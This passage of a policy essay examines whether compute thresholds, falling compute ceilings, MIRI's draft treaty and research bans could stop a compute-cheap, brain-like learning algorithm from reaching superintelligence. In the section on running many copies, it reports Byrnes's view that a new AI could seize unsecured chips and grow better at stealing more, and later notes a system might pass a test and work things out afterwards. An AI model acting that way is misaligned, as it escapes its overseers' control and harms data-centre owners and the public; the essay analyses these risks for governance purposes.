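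None of these laws limits how much compute a developer may use. When a training run falls below the American thresholds, governments mostly lose information about it. In Europe, a developer whose run falls below the threshold may also be exempt from the duty to reduce risks. If premise 5 is right, compute thresholds would not give governments early warning.

### How fast a fixed threshold loses its grip

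Even without a new paradigm, the compute needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve. If it falls by a factor of *a* each year, the time until it has fallen by a factor of *k* is

years = log k / log a

An RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, can perform about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in a year at its peak speed. If an ability now requires 10^26 FLOP of training, that requirement would have to fall by a factor of about 38,000 before one card could do the training in a year.

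| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to 10^25 FLOP | Years to 10^24 | Years to 10^23 | Years to one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The first rate has the best support. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly falls by a factor of 5.3 to 1.8. A rate of 6 is slightly above this range, and 16 is far above it. Progress since 2023 may have been faster, because developers have begun to use much more RL and to train small models on the answers of large ones. But a small model trained that way also depends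 on the larger model's compute, so its own training compute understates the total needed to produce its abilities.

The right-hand column is the least reliable. Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms help small models far less than large ones. If that holds, the computing power needed for an ability might fall tenfold on schedule, but the ability might then take much longer to become possible on a gaming card.

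A fixed threshold also has to serve two conflicting purposes. If leading developers keep using more compute, a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise, or it will catch more and more ordinary ones. A threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall if that ability comes to require less compute. The Commission must amend its thresholds when algorithms or hardware improve, so that they "reflect the state of the art", and California's yearly review is supposed to keep its definition of a frontier model tied to the most advanced models. Both requirements could easily raise the threshold while the compute needed for the dangerous ability was falling. California's legislators recognised part of this problem when they found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require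 further legislation.

Legislation takes time. Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers don't need a safety framework or an audit until January 2028, a year and a half later. That delay matters little if the computing power needed for an ability falls tenfold every two years. But it would use up most of the time in Byrnes's scenario, where the new paradigm takes at most two years to reach superintelligence. On his account, the new system would never have needed 10^26 FLOP, so it could fall below the threshold from the start, without any gradual erosion.

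### A ceiling that falls every year

Yudkowsky proposed a remedy for the erosion of compute limits in a March 2023 essay for *TIME*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted governments to set a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the following years as training algorithms became more efficient. Unlike the thresholds in current law, the ceiling would ban training runs that exceeded it.

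He said this would require governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold, with no exceptions for their own militaries. They would also have to make international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

To hold abilities constant, the ceiling has to fall as fast as algorithms improve:

ceiling after *t* years = starting ceiling / a^t

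Yudkowsky gave no figures, so this example assumes that the ceiling starts at 10^25 FLOP and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. To offset those gains, the ceiling would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after five years and 1.7 × 10^20 after ten. An RTX 4090 running at peak speed can perform 1.7 × 10^20 operations in 24 days, so governments would by then have to police gaming computers as well as data centres. This is roughly why Yudkowsky and Soares called for a halt to efficiency research too.

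Regulators would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving, but companies keep many of their methods secret. If regulators divided the compute ceiling by 3 each year while algorithms became 6 times as efficient each year, then after five years developers could train systems that regulators had expected to need 32 times the permitted compute. Regulators could start with a much lower ceiling to allow for such errors, but that would ban a lot of harmless work.

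A falling ceiling on computing power works best when algorithms improve gradually. If a breakthrough made them a thousand times more efficient, governments would have to lower the ceiling a thousandfold at once, and they could do so only after hearing of the discovery. If Byrnes is right, the ceiling would already have to be below about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, but nobody would accept so low a limit to guard against an algorithm that doesn't yet exist.

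### Who could train such a system

The European Commission observed in its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a handful of companies were developing the models that pose systemic risk, though it allowed that this might change. Byrnes thinks that once researchers know and have developed the new paradigm, tens of thousands of actors around the world will probably be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He considers it only marginally helpful for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what code they run. He also thinks the paradigm's low compute requirement would rule out using governance to hold back AI development.

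He doesn't explain how he arrived at tens of thousands. If one gaming card were enough, millions of people would own the hardware, so he may be counting only those who also have the skill and inclination. His figure would be at least as plausible if training cost a million dollars, which many companies, universities and rich individuals could pay, but far too high if it cost $100 million.

Besides the access effect, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe a "performance effect", in which the same improvement lets each actor get better performance from the compute it already has. Suppose a small laboratory can afford 10^22 FLOP and a leading company 10^26. If a new algorithm makes both 100 times more efficient, the laboratory can do what used to take 10^24 FLOP and the company what used to take 10^28. The company still has 10,000 times as much effective compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large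 developers will tend to discover new abilities first, so governments can learn about dangerous abilities from these developers before everybody else has them.

How much warning this gives depends on how fast algorithms and hardware improve. With better algorithms alone, small developers would need 8.4 years to make up a 10,000-fold difference in computing power if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, 5.1 years if they became 6 times as efficient and 3.3 years if they became 16 times as efficient. Cheaper hardware would shorten all three periods. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect dangerous abilities to become widely available eventually, so they want governments to use the time to prepare defences.

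This is a good argument for keeping watch on the largest developers, but it fails if a small group keeps the algorithm secret and the gain from it outweighs the group's lack of hardware. The argument also depends on whether a large developer's stronger AI can protect people from a small developer's dangerous one. If a system can design a pandemic virus, a better system elsewhere reduces the danger only if somebody uses it for defence, and defence may be harder than designing the virus.

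### Which estimate supports which side

The disagreement depends mostly on how much compute the new learner would need. The table below uses estimates from the earlier discussion of training costs and takeoff, assuming that gaming cards run at peak speed and data-centre GPUs at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware for a run of about 90 days | Position under current law |
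|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with his extra factor of 100 | 6 × 10^20 | 1 gaming card | Below every threshold |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 6 × 10^22 | 100 gaming cards | Below every threshold |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10^24 | 320 data-centre GPUs | Above only the EU's lower level |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^26 | 32,000 data-centre GPUs | An EU systemic risk, and at the edge of the state laws |
| Greenblatt, inefficient first version | 10^27 | 320,000 data-centre GPUs | Above every threshold |

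Either of Byrnes's estimates justifies his pessimism. No government could find every group with a hundred gaming graphics cards, and a computing threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a vast number of harmless projects.

Knoche expects that matching human sample efficiency will take more training compute than leading systems use now. If so, he is right that compute governance would stay relevant. Training the first such learner would take well over 10^26 FLOP, and the laws would already cover its developer. The performance effect would also apply, because only a few developers could use the new method. But algorithms would keep improving. If the compute requirement started at 10^27 FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below the American threshold in about two years.

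Knoche's stated minimum, a thousand times the best consumer GPU, supports his argument much less well than his expectation does. In a year at peak speed, a thousand RTX 4090s could perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a fortieth of the American one. The middle estimate of 10^24 FLOP is similar. Such a run falls below current thresholds, but governments might detect it if they required cloud companies to report customers who rented hundreds of GPUs for months. They would then have to distinguish the dangerous runs from a large number of others, which they couldn't do from the compute figure alone.

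### The hardware to run many copies

Running a trained system also takes chips. Byrnes compares superintelligence to a million sped-up copies of John von Neumann. At his upper limit of 10^14 FLOP per second for one copy at human speed, a data-centre GPU could run four copies, so a million would take 250,000 GPUs and about 325 megawatts. At Carlsmith's middle estimate, they would take 2.5 million GPUs. Running the copies ten times faster than people would multiply either number of GPUs by ten. A group that had trained the system on a gaming card would therefore still need a very large data centre, or many small ones, to run a million sped-up copies.

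Control over large data centres could limit what a system trained with little computing power does, even if it can't prevent the training. Knoche thinks one copy could fit on a consumer GPU, but a million copies would need a million such cards.

Byrnes expects that the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs at human speed. He thinks a new AI could seize unsecured chips, and that the first AI to steal some would become better at stealing more. A group with a hundred data-centre GPUs could start by running about 400 copies of such an AI, as many as the staff of a large research institute, and those copies could work on getting the rest of the chips. Governments could make cloud companies check who is renting their GPUs, but to prevent theft, the owners would have to secure their data centres against an attacker more capable than any they have faced.

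## Whether research on learning algorithms can be restricted

If one gaming card is enough to train a superintelligence, governments can't prevent the training by controlling hardware. They would have to keep people from discovering or sharing the algorithm. Researchers at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty to do this, and Yudkowsky and Soares defend the idea in the online material for their book. Byrnes shares much of their fear but thinks the idea is hopeless.

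### The draft treaty's limits on computing power

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet and describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit all its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using models that exist when the treaty takes effect, but the draft bans further training of them above 10^23 FLOP.

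To enforce these limits, governments would bring every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so 54 RTX 4090s in one place would be too many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The table applies the same speed to the earlier estimates of what a brain-like learner would need.

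| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with his extra factor of 100 | 6 × 10^20 | No permission needed | 11 hours |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 6 × 10^22 | Inspectors must approve, listed techniques only | 6 weeks |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10^24 | At the edge of the ban | 2 years |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^26 | Banned | 200 years |

A run at Byrnes's upper limit would be illegal, because a newly invented learning algorithm wouldn't be on the approved list. But the developer could finish it in six weeks on chips that inspectors wouldn't be required to monitor. If Byrnes's lower figure is right, the run wouldn't break any of the compute limits. The draft also forbids building superintelligence by any means, but inspectors couldn't identify a run that small by measuring compute.

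### Its limits on research

The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the computing power it needs, on ways of training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. An international office would classify this research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Governments would have to stop prohibited research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks, would remain legal.

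Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. At a threefold reduction each year, one H100 could do work that now takes 16 after about two and a half years. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They expect paradigms other than deep learning to need far less computing power, and concede that the agreement "would not be robust to their success".

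Yudkowsky's colleagues also point out that current AI systems need much more data than people do, which suggests that much more data-efficient algorithms have yet to be found. They use this claim (premise 1) as a reason to regulate research.

The notes on the treaty list brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, as fields it might restrict if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. On Byrnes's account, such restrictions would come far too late, because the office, like nearly everyone else, would probably think the new paradigm irrelevant until superintelligence was close.

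A broader version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts, in *Article VIII*, all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, even if they don't yet look dangerous, and into any training method designed for consumer hardware. A brain-like learner would probably still count as machine learning, so the clause on consumer hardware might matter more than the one on other paradigms.

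### How governments would check

Under the draft, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. The United States and China could jointly order inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country.

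Scher and colleagues think restricting research on learning algorithms is feasible because few people can do frontier research. They counted 2,708 contributors named in the reports on six leading models, and from this estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They think only a few hundred of these are critical.

But these are people who build LLMs, and the person who discovers a brain-like algorithm may never have worked for an LLM company. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. That figure is a better guide to how many people governments would have to track, though it leaves out most neuroscientists. Twenty inspections a year might be enough for suspicious data centres, but not for people working at home. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but acknowledge that work on an alternative paradigm might involve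 only a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on chips and papers

In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal for a person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They argue for a low limit because setting it too high would kill everyone, while setting it too low would hamper a few people's projects. They don't expect any chip limit to work forever. Even if nobody could build new LLMs, researchers could learn something about how intelligence works from existing ones and use it to invent algorithms that need less hardware.

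Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they estimate that this would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations. Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, as they would with somebody enriching uranium in a garage. They admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some might share results through an underground network, but they expect research to slow considerably.

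The 99.9 per cent figure is a guess. If it is right, 70 of the 70,000 conference-goers would carry on. By Byrnes's estimate, 70 people could get from the new paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence in about five months. But they would first have to discover the paradigm, which he thinks is the hard part, without journals, grants or an easy way of finding one another.

### How much computing power new algorithms have needed

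If inventing algorithms takes a lot of computing power, a limit on chips would slow the research too, and governments might not need to restrict ideas directly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that researchers with more compute can test more of their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett measured how much compute they have needed in the past. He works at MIRI and also helped write the draft treaty.

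He listed 36 innovations that developers had used to pretrain two open LLMs, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the combined speed of the chips. The last column below shows how long the same number of operations would take on an RTX 4090 at peak speed.

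| Innovation | Operations (FLOP) | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 6 days |
| Rotary position embedding (a way of encoding word order) | 9.6 × 10^19 | 13 days |
| FlashAttention (a faster way of running a transformer) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 12 weeks |
| Tensor parallelism (splitting a network among chips) | 7.0 × 10^22 | 27 years |
| Multi-token prediction (predicting several tokens at once) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 147 years |

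Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under even a very strict cap, such as the compute used to train GPT-2 or the speed of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His figures also show how the draft treaty would have affected these innovations. For 24 of the 36, all the reported experiments together took less than 10^22 FLOP, so the researchers would not have had to report any of their training runs. None of the 36 reached 10^24. Of the 23 innovations whose hardware he could estimate, eight used more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. All eight were techniques for training at very large scale, mostly by dividing the work among many chips. A learner that fits on one gaming card doesn't need those techniques, so the hardware limit would mainly obstruct the research that matters least to the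 basement scenario.

Papers rarely report failed experiments, so the true totals are higher than the study's, although researchers who were short of compute could probably have managed with less. The study also leaves out later work to check that an innovation still helped in larger models. This could be important, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from the transformer grew with scale. If a new algorithm's gains also grew with scale, a cap might prevent even its inventor from realising how good it was.

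Barnett also counted only innovations in LLM pretraining, so his sample provides little evidence about RL agents. EfficientZero is one relevant example. Training it on all 26 Atari games took about 730 GPU-hours, or about four days on eight GPUs of the same kind. No proposed cap would have prevented that work.

Compute caps may become more effective for LLMs. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 if this growth continued. But he adds that strict caps might lead researchers to look for methods that need less compute, both to develop and to use. A cap meant to hold back LLMs could therefore push researchers towards the kind of learner described in premise 2.

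### Progress stored up during a pause

Critics of a pause often object that it would only postpone progress and then release it all at once. If governments stop large training runs but allow research to continue, better algorithms accumulate without anyone using them at full scale. When the pause ends or somebody breaks it, the next large run uses all of them together. After *T* years, a developer with the same budget as before has more effective compute by a factor of

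stored-up gain = (a × h)^T

where *a* is the yearly improvement in algorithms and *h* is the yearly improvement in what a dollar of hardware can do. Barnett gives about 3 for *a* and 1.3 for *h*. A five-year pause would then store up a gain of about 900 times. At the earlier rate of 15 times a year, that is worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, and it might arrive in a single generation of models.

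The pause would still leave the world about two and a half years behind where it would otherwise have been. But safety researchers would have less chance to study the intermediate systems, and the larger jump would make it harder to predict what the next model could do. The critics are right that this is a serious drawback of any pause that limits only hardware, such as the moratorium on new data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders has said he will propose.

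This objection is weaker against the draft treaty, which also restricts research. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress from 3 times a year to 1.2 times, five years of progress would add up to a gain of only about 2.5 times, less than a year's gain at the ordinary rate. Chips could also pile up, since the draft allows factories to keep making them, but it lets the United States and China limit yearly production. Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the chips would let a country that broke the treaty move quickly, but accept this risk so that people can go on using existing AI systems.

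A pause on large training runs wouldn't store up progress towards Byrnes's learner in this way, because that learner never needs a large run. Its inventor could test each improvement at full scale during the pause.

### Why Byrnes thinks restriction will fail

Byrnes would like AGI to arrive later, because he thinks alignment research, which aims to make AI systems want what their developers intend, is nowhere near ready. But in *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that progress towards AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish their results and code. He writes that regulating this work is "a hell of an ask", and so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

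Byrnes also thinks that public campaigns against AI may backfire by helping researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful. The campaigns are mostly about LLMs, and these researchers can say that they dislike LLMs too. He says almost everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as controllability, robustness or interpretability. He believes they are generally sincere but mistaken, and expects them to persuade regulators as well.

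Companies also have commercial reasons to pursue research on learning algorithms. Sutton's Oak Lab hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, which would appeal to people who oppose data centres because of their electricity use. A law that stopped only LLM training would leave Oak Lab and its rivals with more money and more researchers to hire.

This is a good argument against campaigns and laws that single out LLMs, but it doesn't apply to the treaty drafts, which cover other paradigms too. Scher and colleagues avoided a ban on machine learning alone because such a ban might encourage researchers to develop methods that fell outside the definition.

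Byrnes's argument about toy models is harder to answer. Supporters of restriction reply that a restriction doesn't have to be perfect. Most researchers want a salary and a legal career, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication. The start-ups described earlier could hardly raise billions of dollars for illegal research. The small group that developed EfficientZero would also have found it much harder to build without the published papers on MuZero, SPR and SimSiam.

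A ban with real penalties would probably slow the search even if governments caught few people. Byrnes may be right that no government will try one, but that is a political judgment, and the danger he describes would give them a reason to try. A ban couldn't guarantee that nobody finds the algorithm, because one person working alone might find it if the missing idea is as simple as Byrnes thinks.

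### The cost to research, and the record of earlier bans

The United States once tried to control the spread of algorithms by treating encryption software as a munition under its export rules. *Restricting Dangerous Research* describes the case of Peter Junger, a law professor whom the rules would have barred from admitting foreign students to a class that covered such software. He challenged the rules in court and won in 2000, shortly after the government had dropped most of them. A reply to *What could a policy banning AGI look like* observes that the rules made it illegal to export strong encryption but did not prevent it.

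Supporters of a research ban prefer nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Building a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. If Byrnes is right, anyone who learns the algorithm needs only a graphics card to use it, so the failed encryption rules are the closer comparison.

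It would also be hard to define what a ban covers. An Atari agent isn't a general-purpose AI system, so a lawyer could argue that the MIRI draft doesn't restrict research on Atari agents. If the authorities disagreed, they would have to police student projects. The draft exempts robots that do particular tasks, but a method that lets a robot learn one task from ten trials might work for most other tasks too. If the brain uses the algorithm, the most dangerous paper might be a neuroscience paper that describes it.

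*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a critique of the book's proposals, adds that a ban on publication would impair safety research, because safety research overlaps heavily with capabilities research. Its example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

Scher and colleagues grant that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and monitor training, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom much more. People who think superintelligence is both near and lethal may accept the risk of abuse, but those who, like Greenblatt, give the basement scenario a 3 per cent chance have much less reason to accept controls on what scientists may publish.

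### The pacing initiatives of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

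Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, but none of the start-ups described earlier did. An evaluator inside a large company might notice if it began working on a new paradigm, but nobody would be watching a university group or a person working alone. Neither initiative restricts research on algorithms. If the initiatives slowed the leading LLM companies, they might give safety researchers more time, but they would also give a rival paradigm more time to catch up.

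### If restriction fails

The group that finds the algorithm could still keep it secret and delay its own progress to make the system safe, which Byrnes calls burning a lead. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says this would require excellent secrecy and a group far ahead of everyone else, and he expects it to gain months at best. Little work would remain after the first impressive results, so a competitor who learned the main idea could soon catch up.

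Secrecy would also prevent the group from getting much help. Outsiders could not assess the danger, and most alignment researchers could not work on the actual system. Under one provision of the MIRI draft, each country would set up a secure way for researchers to report dangerous discoveries they make by accident, which might reduce this problem. A government could do this without banning any research, and it would give a worried inventor an alternative to publishing the idea or keeping it secret.

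Warning systems conflict with secrecy because they depend on somebody outside the group learning what it has built. Byrnes adds that a test of a brain-like system could mislead the people who ran it, since the system might fail to understand something during the test and work it out afterwards. Whistleblower protection would help in a company of two dozen people, but not if the inventor worked alone.

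Byrnes puts most of his effort into early alignment work. He studies how the brain's innate drives make people care about one another, hoping to design reward functions that would do the same for a brain-like AI. He thinks people must do this work before the new paradigm looks important. By the time its systems could help with alignment, he argues, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for them.

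This safety work doesn't require governments to find the inventor, and it can begin before anyone knows the algorithm. But it depends on Byrnes being roughly right about what kind of system will be built, since a reward function designed for a brain-like learner might be useless for a different one. Whoever discovers the algorithm would also have to know about the safety work and be willing to use it, even if that took longer.
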